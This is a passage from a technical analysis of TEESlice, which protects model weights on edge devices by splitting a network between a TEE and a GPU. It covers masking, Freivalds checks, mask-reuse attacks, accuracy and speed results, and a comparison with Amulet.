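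The old classifier provides the accuracy target, and it can serve as the teacher in NetTailor's loss if it has the same architecture as the backbone. An old VGG16 could not provide layer-by-layer targets for a ResNet18, but the ResNet18 could still learn from the VGG16's final outputs.

Training the slices is harder for a firm that has deleted its patients' photographs, perhaps because it promised to. The firm could have the old classifier label public pictures of skin, then train the slices on those. Morgado and Vasconcelos cite earlier work that trained smaller networks in much this way. For a medical product, though, the firm would need new, properly labeled photographs to check the result.

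Later updates should be easier. When the firm collects more photographs, it can retrain the slices on the same backbone and send each camera only the new private part.

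## How do the secure and exposed parts run together?

A camera running TEESlice passes data between its GPU and its TEE about 17 times to classify one photograph. The TEE masks the data it sends out and can check the results that come back. Both techniques come from Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh built for cloud servers.

### One photograph, layer by layer

The backbone, ResNet18, has 17 convolutions in sequence with σ functions between them. Li and colleagues run the convolutions on the GPU and keep the slices and the σ functions in the TEE. Suppose the photograph has passed through the first two layers, so the TEE holds layer 2's output, the features x₂. The frozen block L₃ comes next, with the slice A₂₃ beside it.

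1. The TEE masks x₂ and sends the masked numbers to the GPU.
2. The GPU applies the block's first convolution and returns the result.
3. The TEE removes the effect of the mask, applies σ, masks the new features with fresh random numbers and sends them out.
4. The GPU applies the second convolution and returns the result.
5. The TEE removes the effect of the second mask and runs A₂₃ on its own unmasked copy of x₂. It adds the two results in proportion to their importance numbers and applies σ, which gives x₃.

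The later blocks work the same way. At the end, the TEE applies the private output layer and releases only a label. Pruning slices doesn't reduce the number of exchanges, because the TEE still has to apply σ between convolutions. This traffic is practical only because the two processors sit in the same machine. Tramèr and Boneh counted more than 50 MB transferred per picture for VGG16, and in Li and colleagues' tests the transfers took over a third of the running time.

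### Why hide data that passes through a public network?

From the first slice onwards, the features passing through the backbone contain slice outputs, so exposing them is not harmless even though anyone can download the backbone. The GPU needs these features as the input to its next convolution.

If the TEE sent out x₂ and x₃ unmasked, the attacker could run the public block on x₂ and subtract its contribution from x₃ to find what the slice had added. Since the slice only multiplies and adds, its weights are the unknowns in a set of linear equations. With 256 channels in and out, each output channel has 256 unknown weights, and each photograph's 14 × 14 feature map supplies 196 equations for them. Roughly two photographs would be enough, though the attacker might need a few more because the σ function hides negative results. A limit of 500 queries would therefore not protect the weights.

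Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom to protect a customer's data from a cloud server that already had the model, so it leaves every weight on the GPU unprotected. Zhang and colleagues left Slalom out of their benchmark because it cannot stop anyone from stealing the model. With a public backbone, the weights on the GPU are not secret, so Slalom's technique for protecting the customer's data can protect the private slices instead.

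### How the mask works

The TEE first converts the features to whole numbers. Tramèr and Boneh multiply each number by 2⁸ = 256 and round it, so 0.39 becomes 100 and 0.78 becomes 200. Li and colleagues describe the result as an 8-bit representation. This rounding, called quantization, reduced accuracy by less than 0.5% on the networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested.

The TEE then chooses a prime number p and does its arithmetic modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. For each feature it draws a random number between 0 and p − 1. These random numbers are the mask, r. If h is the list of quantized features and W the layer's weights, the TEE sends out h + r, and the GPU returns

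W(h + r) = Wh + Wr

The TEE wants Wh. It already has Wr, the layer's response to the mask, because neither W nor r depends on the photograph, so it could obtain the response in advance. Subtracting the response leaves Wh. (The response has to leave out the list b that the layer adds at the end, or the subtraction would remove b from the answer.)

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with weights (3, 5) and input (100, 200). Its true output is 3 × 100 + 5 × 200 = 1300. The table shows the masking step by step for two different primes.

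| Step, modulo the prime | Prime 10,007 | Prime 257 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | (4321, 9876) | (150, 90) |
| Masked input sent to the GPU | (4421, 69) | (250, 33) |
| Result from the GPU | 3601 | 144 |
| Response to the mask | 2301 | 129 |
| Result minus response | 1300 | 15 |

In both columns the mask hides the input completely. An attacker who sees 250 learns nothing about the 100 behind it, because for every possible input there is exactly one mask that gives 250, and all masks are equally likely. In practice the TEE generates the mask from a short secret seed with a standard cipher, so the protection is as strong as that cipher.

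The method only works for operations that multiply by fixed weights and add. Suppose σ replaces negative numbers with zero, the feature is −5 and the mask is 8. The GPU would receive their sum, 3, and return σ(3) = 3. Subtracting σ(8) = 8 gives −5, but the correct answer is 0. The TEE therefore has to apply σ itself, which is practical because σ accounts for little of the computation. The standard attention step in language models causes a similar problem because it multiplies features by other features.

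### How large the prime has to be

The second column of the table gives the wrong answer, although its prime, 257, satisfies the condition in both TEESlice papers. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that decryption works as long as p > 2⁸ = 256, and Li and colleagues repeated this in 2024. The TEE ends up with 15 instead of 1300 because 15 is the remainder when 1300 is divided by 257.

The condition is enough to recover an 8-bit input, since a number below 256 doesn't change when reduced modulo 257. But the TEE needs the layer's output, which is a sum of many products and can be far larger. The prime therefore has to exceed the whole range of outputs. If outputs can be negative, the TEE represents −7 as p − 7, and reading the sign correctly requires

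p > 2B

where B is the largest absolute value that any output can take.

In a real network, B can be very large. Each output of a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels is a sum of 576 products. If every input were 255 and every weight 127, the sum would be nearly 19 million. Real sums are much smaller because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Tramèr and Boneh correctly state that p must be larger than every value computed in the network. They found that values in their networks stayed within 2²⁴ and used p = 2²⁴ − 3.

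The mistake probably didn't affect the TEESlice experiments, because Li and colleagues say they choose "a large prime" and their prototype reuses Slalom's code. But if a firm built its own system from the published condition, its classifier would produce nonsense. The firm should also measure the range on the finished hybrid model, since the slices change the features entering each backbone layer.

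With a large prime p, the GPU has to multiply much larger numbers than it would without masking, because the masked numbers are spread over the whole range up to p. Tramèr and Boneh had to use double-precision arithmetic to keep the results exact.

### Checking the GPU's answers

The attacker controls the GPU and can make it return anything. A false result could make the camera misclassify a mole. It could also help a thief, because adding a chosen error to the GPU's result adds the same error to the features inside the TEE, with or without a mask. The thief could then give the slices inputs that no photograph would produce and see how the label changes.

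Slalom and TEESlice check the GPU's multiplications with a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The test compares one random combination of the outputs with the same combination computed from the inputs. This avoids repeating the full multiplication in the TEE, which would defeat the purpose of using the GPU.

Suppose the layer from the example has a second output, with weights (2, 7). For the input (100, 200), the correct outputs are 1300 and 1600. The TEE has secretly chosen two random numbers, s = (4, 9), one for each output. Before any photograph arrives, it combines the weights in the same proportions:

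- first input: 4 × 3 + 9 × 2 = 30
- second input: 4 × 5 + 9 × 7 = 83

When the results come back, it computes the combination both ways:

- from the outputs: 4 × 1300 + 9 × 1600 = 19,600
- from the inputs: 30 × 100 + 83 × 200 = 19,600

The two totals agree. If the GPU had returned 1601 for the second output, the first total would have been 19,609, and the TEE would have stopped.

A false answer of 1309 and 1596 would also pass, because the errors of +9 and −4 cancel when multiplied by 4 and 9, so the total is still 19,600. But finding such errors deliberately requires knowing s. If the TEE draws each secret number from N possibilities, a false answer passes with a probability of at most 1/N. Tramèr and Boneh drew from about a million possibilities and ran the test twice on every layer. For a 50-layer network, they put the chance of any false result passing at less than 1 in 22 billion.

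The test saves no computation on a layer this small, but it saves a lot on a layer of realistic size. A 3 × 3 convolution that turns a 64 × 56 × 56 feature map into another of the same size takes about 116 million multiplications, while the test takes about 400,000, one per input and one per output. The TEE also no longer needs the backbone's weights during inference, only the combined weights, which reduced the memory footprint of VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

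The test checks the GPU's arithmetic only modulo p, so it would not catch a prime that is too small. With p = 257, answers of 15 and 1300 would both pass because they are equal modulo p.

Tramèr and Boneh's protocol tests every layer of every picture. Li and colleagues say the test can run "periodically" but don't give a frequency. If the TEE tested one picture in ten at random, an attacker who tampered with every picture would get about nine through before being caught. That seems acceptable if the TEE then shuts down permanently, but much less so if the attacker can restart it.

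### Where the masks come from

Each mask needs a matching response, and the camera can use the pair only once. A 64 × 56 × 56 feature map contains 200,704 numbers, so at four bytes each, its mask takes up about 0.8 MB. If the convolution keeps the same size, the response takes up another 0.8 MB, for a total of about 1.6 MB per layer per picture.

In Tramèr and Boneh's scheme, the TEE regenerates each mask from its seed when needed and stores only the responses, encrypted, in ordinary memory or on disk. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the outputs of ResNet18's 20 convolutions (including three on shortcuts between blocks) total about 2.5 million numbers, so the camera must store about 10 MB of responses per picture. Nearly a third of this is for the first convolution, which the firm could leave unmasked because its input is the photograph, which the attacker already has.

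Computing the responses is a bigger problem than storing them. The GPU can't compute them, because it would have to see the masks. In Slalom, the TEE does this by running all the network's linear layers on random numbers, once for every future picture. In *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024), Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues pointed out that this preparation and the later inference together take longer than running the whole network in the TEE.

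Slalom's published speeds leave this preparation out. On VGG16, Tramèr and Boneh measured a 20.3-fold speedup over running everything in the enclave when they only checked results, and a 10.7-fold speedup when they also masked the data. Bruhns and colleagues found that the demonstration code computes the responses outside the enclave, with a comment that this is "obviously insecure". The shortcut doesn't invalidate the speeds, but they apply to a device that already has a stock of responses. Li and colleagues also treat the preparation as offline work that adds nothing to inference time, so the same presumably applies to TEESlice.

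Whether this matters depends on how busy the device is. Li and colleagues measured ResNet18 running entirely inside SGX at 7.67 pictures per second, and the device should prepare responses at about the same rate. A clinic that photographs 500 moles a day would need about a minute of preparation overnight and 5 GB of disk space. A camera analyzing video at 30 frames per second would use responses four times as fast as it could make them, so it could run only about a fifth of the time. After that, the system runs out of masks and slows sharply, as Bruhns and colleagues note.

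Li and colleagues also suggest that the model's provider could compute the responses and send each camera a supply of seeds and responses in advance. Saini and colleagues consider a similar arrangement and object that the device would no longer be self-contained and would depend on its network connection. The arrangement would also require sending far more data than if the camera sent the picture to the provider's server to be classified, because the responses for one picture are more than 60 times the size of the uncompressed picture. It makes sense mainly where patients' photographs must not leave the clinic.

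### What goes wrong when masks are reused

The tempting way out is to prepare a few masks and use them repeatedly. The simplest version fails at once. If the TEE adds the same mask r to two sets of features, h and h′, the attacker can subtract one message from the other:

(h + r) − (h′ + r) = h − h′

The mask has gone, and what remains is the exact difference between two sets of features.

A subtler version stores perhaps ten secret masks with their responses and makes each new mask by adding the stored masks in random proportions. The TEE gets the new response by adding the stored responses in the same proportions, which takes little computation. Saini and colleagues showed in February 2026 that this isn't secure, even though no two masks are the same and each looks freshly random.

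The reason is easiest to see with a single stored mask. Suppose the TEE hides three numbers, and every mask is a random multiple t of the secret list (1, 2, 4). It sends out

h₁ + t, h₂ + 2t, h₃ + 4t

The second number minus twice the first is h₂ − 2h₁, whatever t was, so this combination of the data stays uncovered even though the mask changes every time. Saini and colleagues worked with a layer of 14,336 numbers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With ten stored masks, every message from a layer that size leaves 14,326 independent combinations uncovered. The stored masks are secret, but each message reveals a little about the pattern they share, and slightly more than ten messages are enough to work it out completely. Storing more masks only delays the attack. In the experiments it succeeded every time, and the time it took grew in proportion to the number of stored masks. Mixing a random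 selection of the stored masks each time didn't prevent it either.

Saini and colleagues tested two attacks, both on simulations of the protocols. The first targeted a system like TransLinkGuard, which protects a language model by shuffling its weights and uses masks to keep the shuffling secret. Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about 100 minutes for a 405-billion-parameter model. They list TransLinkGuard's masks as one-time pads, which are used only once, but their simulation used mixed masks because they judged that fresh ones would be too slow. The attack therefore breaks a likely shortcut and would not work against a version of TransLinkGuard built with truly fresh masks.

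The second attack was on SOTER's method of checking the GPU, which the newer system TSQP also uses. SOTER hides test inputs with known answers among the real data, and its published design reuses stored tests, mixing ten to make each new one. An attacker who has learned the pattern can recognize the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' test doesn't have this weakness, although Tramèr and Boneh reuse the same secret numbers s for many layers and pictures. Unlike a mask, which is part of every message the TEE sends out, these numbers never leave the TEE, so the attacker has no messages to learn them from.

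Saini and colleagues list TEESlice among the designs that they believe would need a stored set of masks to run efficiently at scale, but they did not attack it. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe TEESlice as drawing a new random mask each time, so the attack applies only if a firm builds it with reused masks. The attacker would then recover information about the features and could use it to work towards recovering the slices.

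The temptation to reuse masks is stronger with some models than others. Saini and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 187 seconds to produce its first word when the TEE computed each response as it was needed, compared with 3.61 seconds with a stored set. That comparison doesn't include preparing single-use responses while the device is idle, but this would not help much with a language model. By their figures, each word-sized piece of text needs more than 2 seconds of preparation, so a thousand of them would take over half an hour. The clinic's image classifier needs only about a minute of preparation a day, so the camera firm has no good reason to reuse masks.

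The firm still has to prevent accidental reuse of masks. A camera that runs out of responses must wait or refuse to answer. The attacker also controls the disk where the responses are stored. They could cut the power and restore yesterday's copy, so that the TEE uses yesterday's masks on today's pictures. To prevent this, the TEE needs a record of used masks that survives a restart and that the camera's owner can't roll back.

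## What does the approach cost in accuracy, speed and memory?

On average, hybrid models built to replace a fine-tuned ResNet18 lost about 1.5% of its accuracy and took about five times as long per picture as the same network on an unprotected GPU. The published headline figures for TEESlice are better, with an average accuracy loss of 0.34% and an 18-fold speedup over full shielding. But most of the comparisons behind those figures are between a hybrid based on ResNet18 and a reference model of a different design.

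### Accuracy on twenty classifiers

Li and colleagues trained hybrids to match five reference models on each of the four benchmark datasets. Each cell gives the reference model's accuracy, then the hybrid's. The last column gives the average relative change for each row.

| Reference model | UTKFace | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | CIFAR-100 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.42% → 88.92% | 83.71% → 86.37% | 76.54% → 80.17% | 56.46% → 61.96% | +4.3% |
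| ResNet18 | 86.97% → 88.24% | 95.47% → 93.65% | 87.51% → 86.22% | 79.94% → 76.79% | −1.5% |
| ResNet34 | 87.69% → 89.55% | 91.11% → 91.75% | 88.22% → 86.15% | 81.00% → 76.53% | −1.3% |
| VGG16 | 89.19% → 89.46% | 91.62% → 93.06% | 89.67% → 89.42% | 73.03% → 73.11% | +0.4% |
| VGG19 | 89.96% → 89.46% | 92.48% → 92.70% | 89.62% → 90.70% | 71.38% → 73.15% | +0.8% |

Li and colleagues leave AlexNet out of their average because it is a weaker network than the backbone, so the hybrid has an unfair advantage. They give the average relative loss over the other 16 cases as 0.34%. (The accuracies in the table give 0.36%.)

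That average combines gains on the VGG networks with losses on the ResNets. The pruning rule was supposed to keep every hybrid within 1% of its reference model, but five of the 20 hybrids, all ResNets, fall outside that limit. The largest losses are on CIFAR-100, where the hybrids' accuracy is 3.9% below ResNet18's and 5.5% below ResNet34's in relative terms.

All 20 hybrids have a ResNet18 backbone, so only the ResNet18 row isolates the effect of the private slices. In the AlexNet and VGG rows, the change in accuracy also reflects the switch to a different network. A fine-tuned ResNet18 beats VGG16 by almost 7 percentage points on CIFAR-100, so a hybrid could lose almost that much accuracy relative to ResNet18 and still match VGG16. The ResNet34 row puts the hybrid at a disadvantage, because it compares the hybrid with a deeper network than its own backbone. However, the ResNet34 reference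 model looks undertrained on CIFAR-10, where it scores 4 points below the shallower ResNet18, so the hybrid's small gain there is probably due more to a weak reference model than to the method.

In the ResNet18 row, accuracy fell on three datasets and rose on one. The 1.82-point loss on CIFAR-10 raised the error rate from 4.53% to 6.35%, which is 40% more mistakes. The camera firm should also look at how its own classifier's errors change, because a missed melanoma matters more than a small change in average accuracy.

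### Why did CIFAR-100 suffer most?

The drop on CIFAR-100 is too large to be an accident of which pictures were in the test set. With 10,000 test pictures, chance would typically move the gap between two models by about half a point, and the gap for ResNet18 is 3.15 points. (Different training runs also vary, and the table gives only one accuracy for each model.)

Li and colleagues call the overall loss negligible and don't discuss CIFAR-100 separately. The appendices to Zhang and colleagues' paper don't explain the drop either, and the guide to their code, as copied on the index site Ecosyste.ms, doesn't explain it. The guide does list a script for testing whether the accuracy losses are significant.

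In the table, the CIFAR-100 hybrids built to match VGG16 and VGG19 both reached about 73% accuracy, slightly above their targets. Those built to match the ResNets reached only about 77%, against targets of 79.1% and 80.2%. About 77% seems to be the limit for this backbone and training method on CIFAR-100. Excessive pruning seems a less likely cause of the shortfall, because the ResNet18 hybrid kept more slices on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, judging by its shielded share of computation (5.33% against 3.80%).

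The design of the slices could cause such a ceiling, because slices can't detect new shapes, and telling 100 classes apart probably requires more new features than telling 10 apart. The backbone may also be too weak, since Li and colleagues' vision transformers lost almost no accuracy on the same dataset. They don't report the accuracy of the densely sliced models, which would show how much was lost before pruning.

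The hybrid's accuracy stayed near 77%, below its target of 79.1%. The pruning procedure should not have saved it, so either the accuracy checks used different pictures from the final test or the experiments did not follow the procedure.

### What the significance test shows

Both TEESlice papers support the claim of no accuracy loss with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between paired results by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the gains and losses separately. For the 16 pairs without AlexNet, the gains total 62 and the losses 74. If gains and losses were equally likely, each total would average about 68. A split at least this uneven would then occur by chance about three times in four, which is the reported p-value of 0.75.

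The test found no consistent difference across the 16 pairs, but this doesn't show that the models are equally accurate. A test can miss a difference when there are few cases or when real losses in some cases offset gains in others. Here the ResNet losses offset the VGG gains, which come partly from replacing VGG with a better network.

Testing only the four ResNet18 pairs wouldn't settle the question, because the smallest p-value the test can give with four pairs is 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It would be better to choose an acceptable loss in advance, such as the 1% in the pruning rule, and check whether the results rule out a larger one. They don't for ResNet18, where the average loss is 1.5%.

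### Rounding at deployment

The accuracies in the table probably also leave out a small loss from the 8-bit rounding that masking requires. Neither TEESlice paper makes this clear, but the guide to the code puts model training and the secure-hardware prototype in separate directories and describes the prototype only as a source of timing results.

Tramèr and Boneh found that similar rounding reduced accuracy by less than 0.5% on their networks, so the loss is likely to be small. It would still matter for a hybrid whose accuracy is already barely acceptable. The camera firm should measure accuracy on the finished device with masking turned on.

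### How much runs in the TEE

The next table summarizes computation, memory and speed. The shielded shares are averages over the four datasets, while the memory figures and hybrid speeds are ranges. Speeds are in images per second, measured on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor, SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card.

| Reference model | Shielded share of computation | Secure memory | Reference, fully shielded | Hybrid | Reference, unprotected processor | Reference, unprotected GPU |
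|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10.0% | 40–64 MB | 6.6 | 41–86 | 61 | 495 |
| ResNet18 | 4.4% | 32–57 MB | 7.7 | 47–65 | 80 | 289 |
| ResNet34 | 2.0% | 42–57 MB | 3.7 | 40–61 | 46 | 102 |
| VGG16 | 0.45% | 35–55 MB | 1.6 | 42–73 | 11 | 103 |
| VGG19 | 0.34% | 34–45 MB | 1.3 | 52–71 | 9 | 84 |

Zhang and colleagues reported an average shielded share of 4.95% for their 12 main cases. In Li and colleagues' paper, adding ResNet34 and VGG19 lowered the average to 3.44%, and they suggest that deeper models need proportionally fewer slices. But the backbone is ResNet18 in every case, so a deeper reference model does not make the hybrid deeper.

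A more likely reason is that the shares are percentages of the reference model's arithmetic. ResNet34 needs about twice as much arithmetic as ResNet18, and its shares are about half as large. VGG16 needs roughly eight times as much as ResNet18, and its shares are about a tenth as large. The amount of work in the TEE therefore varies much less than the percentages do. ResNet18's figure of 4.4% is the most useful for a firm planning its own system.

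Even 4.4% is far below the average of 82% or more that partitioning after training needed to stop model stealing. The gap is smaller for membership inference alone, where hiding layers from the output end required an average of 21% over the 20 cases. In three cases, shielding a few random layers stopped membership inference with less computation than TEESlice, but it did not stop model stealing.

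The shielded share also leaves out some of the TEE's work, because Li and colleagues' formulas count the arithmetic in convolutional, fully connected and normalization layers but not in the σ functions or the masking.

### Memory on smaller devices

The hybrids used 32 to 64 MB of secure memory, within the roughly 93 MB that SGX made available to programs on that generation of processor.

The slices probably account for little of this memory, because all of ResNet18's weights take up only 43 MB and each slice is a small fraction of the size of the layer beside it. Most of the rest is presumably features, masks and working space, though Li and colleagues don't break the total down. If so, further pruning would save less memory than one might expect, and processing large photographs could require more.

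On Arm hardware, memory is a bigger obstacle. OP-TEE's 32 MB limit would rule out 19 of the 20 hybrids, and the other needs 31.92 MB, which leaves almost no room for anything else. A firm could presumably reduce memory use by processing features in smaller batches, or use a board that lets it reserve more secure memory, but the TEESlice experiments didn't test either option.

The approach cannot run on the smallest devices. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), microcontrollers with the reduced version of TrustZone have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory. The secure side would also need its own software for running neural networks, which adds to the code the firm has to trust.

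### Where the time goes

Every hybrid processed at least 40 pictures per second, above the 30 that Li and colleagues take as the minimum for real-time use. None of the fully shielded networks reached 8 pictures per second. A ResNet18 hybrid took about 17 milliseconds per picture, split roughly as follows in the published breakdown.

| Stage | Share of time | Approximate time per picture |
|---|---|---|
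| Private slices in the TEE | 40.5% | 6.9 ms |
| Transfers between TEE and GPU | 35.6% | 6.1 ms |
| σ functions in the TEE | 21.0% | 3.6 ms |
| Backbone on the GPU | 2.8% | 0.5 ms |

The slices perform about 4% of the arithmetic but take 40% of the time, roughly as expected from a slow TEE. Running all of ResNet18 in the TEE took 130 ms, so 4.4% of that work should take about 5.7 ms.

The backbone's time looks too low. The unprotected ResNet18 took 3.5 ms on the same GPU, and nearly all of its arithmetic is in the convolutions that the hybrid's backbone also performs. Perhaps the measured transfer time includes some of the GPU's work. Either way, a faster GPU would help very little. Faster transfers would help more. So would pruning, but even removing every slice would make the hybrid at most 1.7 times as fast, because the transfers and σ functions would remain.

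Li and colleagues also ran the backbone on the CPU, outside the enclave, instead of on the GPU. This reduced the ResNet18 hybrids' average speed by only about a quarter, from 58 to 43 pictures per second, so a device without a GPU could still get most of the benefit.

These times exclude preparing the masks. Reviewers of the 2023 paper raised this omission, and Zhang and colleagues replied that a device could request more masks from the model's vendor once fewer than 5% were left.

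### How much of the speedup comes from a smaller network?

Zhang and colleagues report that their 12 hybrids were on average 18.37 times as fast as the fully shielded reference models. The four VGG16 results, between 27 and 47 times, raise this average, which is about 8 times without them. Li and colleagues' larger set averages 23 times because it adds VGG19, though they repeat the older figure in their summary.

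The 47-fold result is for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The fully shielded VGG16 processed 1.55 pictures per second and the hybrid 72.80. But the hybrid contains no VGG16, only a ResNet18 with slices. A fully shielded ResNet18 manages 7.67 pictures per second, so the speedup has two parts:

- replacing VGG16 with ResNet18: 7.67 / 1.55 = 4.9 times
- dividing ResNet18 between TEE and GPU: 72.80 / 7.67 = 9.5 times

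Multiplying the two gives 47. The firm could get the first factor without TEESlice, by fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet18 and shielding all of it. This would improve accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets and lower it by about 2 points on STL10 and UTKFace.

The 20 hybrids ran 5.3 to 11.2 times as fast as a fully shielded ResNet18, with an average of 7.5. Zhang and colleagues claimed a speedup of up to 10 times in their May 2024 slides, which is closer to these figures than the paper's average is.

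Speedups are even harder to compare across systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for AI on mobile devices, reports that TensorShield achieves a speedup of up to 25.35 times over earlier inference in TEEs, but this figure is a maximum and uses a different baseline. TensorShield also needs between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes to profile the hardware before use, plus repeated evaluations to choose which weights to shield.

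An ordinary ResNet18 ran at 80 pictures per second on the same Intel chip without the enclave or the GPU, faster than any of TEESlice's four ResNet18 hybrids. Most of the enclave's slowness here therefore came from SGX's limits on memory and processor cores, not from the lack of a GPU.

A newer TEE without those limits could make dividing the network unnecessary. If the Intel chip had the 22% overhead that Abdollahi and colleagues estimated for Arm's CCA, it would process about 65 pictures per second with all of ResNet18 protected, the same as the fastest ResNet18 hybrid. This is only a rough guide because their estimate is for a different architecture.

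The camera firm might not need TEESlice's extra speed. A fully shielded ResNet18 takes 0.13 seconds per photograph, and a doctor examining one mole would barely notice the difference between that and TEESlice's 0.017 seconds. Full shielding would also preserve the reference model's accuracy and avoid masks. TEESlice makes more sense if the camera analyzes live video, the network is much larger, or the TEE is slower than the one in this desktop.

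### Amulet's alternative

A firm that already has a good classifier may not want to retrain it. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes disguising all the weights of an existing model, then running the whole model on the GPU. The TEE prepares the disguised weights, disguises each input and recovers each answer. It exchanges data with the GPU twice per picture, compared with about 17 times for TEESlice.

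A single multiplication shows the idea. Suppose the input is 3 and the private weight is 5. The TEE multiplies the input by a secret number, 2, and sends out 6. It has already divided the weight by 2 and multiplied it by another secret number, 7, to get 17.5. The GPU computes 6 × 17.5 = 105, and dividing by 7 gives the correct answer, 15. Amulet uses secret matrices instead of single numbers, so it also mixes the channels together. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the secret matrices before and after a layer with weights W, the GPU stores

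Q₁⁻¹WQ₂

The next layer's weights begin with Q₂⁻¹, which cancels Q₂, so the calculation can continue without returning to the TEE.

The σ functions need an extra step because they don't work on mixed features. Before each one, the GPU multiplies the features by matrices that undo the mixing but leave the features shuffled and scaled by positive random numbers. Replacing negative numbers with zero still works on features in this form. The GPU then multiplies the result by other matrices to restore the original mixing.

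Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super, using code adapted from TEESlice. The table shows their results alongside Li and colleagues' results for ResNet18 hybrids.

| | TEESlice with ResNet18 | Amulet |
|---|---|---|
| Time compared with an unprotected GPU | 4.4–6.2 times as long | 2.8–4.8 times as long, across all models |
| Speed compared with full shielding | 6.1–8.5 times as fast | 8–9 times as fast |
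| Change in accuracy | −3.9% to +1.5% | None measured |
| Retraining | Required | Not required |
| Preparation for each picture | About 130 ms | About 6 ms for ResNet18 |

In Mao and colleagues' comparison, Amulet was about two to three times as fast as TEESlice. The results in the table suggest a smaller difference, especially since the slowest Amulet results came from ResNets. Hardware may explain part of the discrepancy. Amulet does nearly all its work on the GPU, so it benefits from a faster one, while TEESlice spends most of its time in the TEE and on transfers. Mao and colleagues also had to adapt TEESlice to their machine, and researchers rarely tune a competing system as carefully as their own.

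Their accuracy comparison adds little new evidence about TEESlice. They report that it reduced ResNet18's accuracy by 1.82 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.15 points on CIFAR-100. Both drops exactly match those in Li and colleagues' table, even though the accuracies differ. An independent rerun would be unlikely to match both drops to the second decimal place.

Amulet's main overhead is storage. The disguised ResNet18 takes 56 MB instead of 43 MB, and a disguised ResNet50 takes 266 MB instead of 90 MB. This is ordinary memory, which is cheap. Preparing the ResNet18 weights is a one-time step that took 0.07 seconds.

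### Does Amulet buy the same protection?

Amulet's lower overhead would make it the better choice for most firms if it protected the weights as well as TEESlice does. But unlike TEESlice, it gives the attacker every private weight in disguised form, so the weights are safe only if the attacker can't undo the disguise. Mao and colleagues present proofs that the data sent to the GPU reveals nothing about the weights or the features.

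The claim about the features can't be strictly true. The GPU has to replace negative numbers with zero, and multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so the attacker can see what fraction of the features are negative.

There also appears to be a more serious problem in the matrices that undo the mixing. They contain the columns of Q⁻¹, the inverse of a layer's secret matrix, combined with random numbers by a Kronecker product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. Suppose a column of Q⁻¹ is (2, 5) and the random numbers are (0.3, 0.8). The GPU receives

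(0.6, 1.6, 1.5, 4.0)

The first and third numbers are 0.6 and 1.5, a ratio of 2 to 5. The random numbers changed the column's scale but not its direction. Amulet also shuffles the order of the columns but leaves each column intact.

An attacker who reads these columns for two successive σ functions could remove the disguise from the layer between them and recover its true weights, with their channels reordered and rescaled. The same reordering and rescaling carry over to the next layer and cancel out, so the recovered layers would behave like the originals. The attack would need no queries and no public network to compare against. The attack follows from the published formulas, so an implementation that builds the matrices differently might not be vulnerable.

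Other disguises have failed despite arguments for their security. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports an attack that breaks ArrowCloak, which was designed to resist attacks that match disguised weights to public ones by direction. The camera firm would be unwise to choose Amulet for its speed until cryptographers have examined the matrices it gives to the GPU.

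## Does it leave an attacker with only the model's answers?

If every part of TEESlice works as designed, a thief who records everything outside the TEE learns no more about the private slices than they could from the camera's labels alone. A short argument shows this, and the published tests mostly support it. But a thief can still learn a good deal from the labels, especially if they know the backbone.

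### The security argument

The argument rests on four claims about what the thief can see:

1. The weights on the GPU have never met private data, so the thief could have downloaded them.
2. A fresh mask hides every set of features that leaves the TEE, so each message looks like random numbers.
3. The GPU's replies add nothing, because anyone can compute them from those random numbers and the public weights.
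4. The only other thing that leaves the TEE is a label.

Suppose a rival has never seen the camera's traffic but has the public backbone, the layout of the slices, and the camera's labels for a few photographs. The rival can forge a recording of the traffic by drawing random numbers for each outgoing message, running the public convolutions on them to get the replies, and adding the real label at the end. No one could tell this forgery from a genuine recording without breaking the cipher that generates the masks. So the rival could work out anything the thief can work out from the real traffic, using only the public backbone, the layout and the labels. Cryptographers call this a simulation argument.

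Zhang and colleagues defended the masks on similar grounds when reviewers questioned them, calling the masked data provably secure against any cryptanalysis.

The argument shows only that a divided hybrid is as safe as the same hybrid running entirely inside the TEE. It doesn't show whether the hybrid is as safe as the reference model, and one of the two might be easier to copy from the labels it returns.

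### Where the premises can fail

The claim that the exposed weights are public can easily become false by accident. ResNet18 contains normalization layers, which rescale features using averages collected during training. In common software such as PyTorch, freezing the weights doesn't stop these averages from updating. If the firm later merged them into the convolutions, a standard way to speed up a network, the GPU would receive weights that depend on patients' photographs. The firm can check for this by comparing the exposed file with the one it downloaded.

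The claim about masks fails if the TEE reuses them, as Saini and colleagues showed for other systems.

A thief can also send back false replies. If the TEE runs Freivalds' test only occasionally, some will go undetected and give the thief labels that the rival in the argument could not obtain. But the thief learns nothing about the slices from a failed test, because the result depends on the error and the TEE's secret numbers, not on the features.

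The last claim depends partly on a product decision. A doctor might reasonably want the camera to show "suspicious, 83%" instead of just "suspicious". Scores would also help a thief attack a fully shielded network, so TEESlice would still match full shielding, but both would protect less.

### What the layout gives away

Because pruning depends on the private photographs, an attacker can learn a little from which slices survived, and can probably find out which did by timing the TEE. The TEE runs the slices between receiving one result from the GPU and sending the next message, so a longer gap suggests more slices at that point.

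An attacker can learn little from the layout. With ResNet18, it shows only which of 33 possible slices were kept, so it holds at most 33 bits, roughly four letters of text. By comparison, a single slice can have 65,536 weights. The layout probably reveals how hard the task is, since the ResNet18 hybrid seems to have kept more slices for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10.

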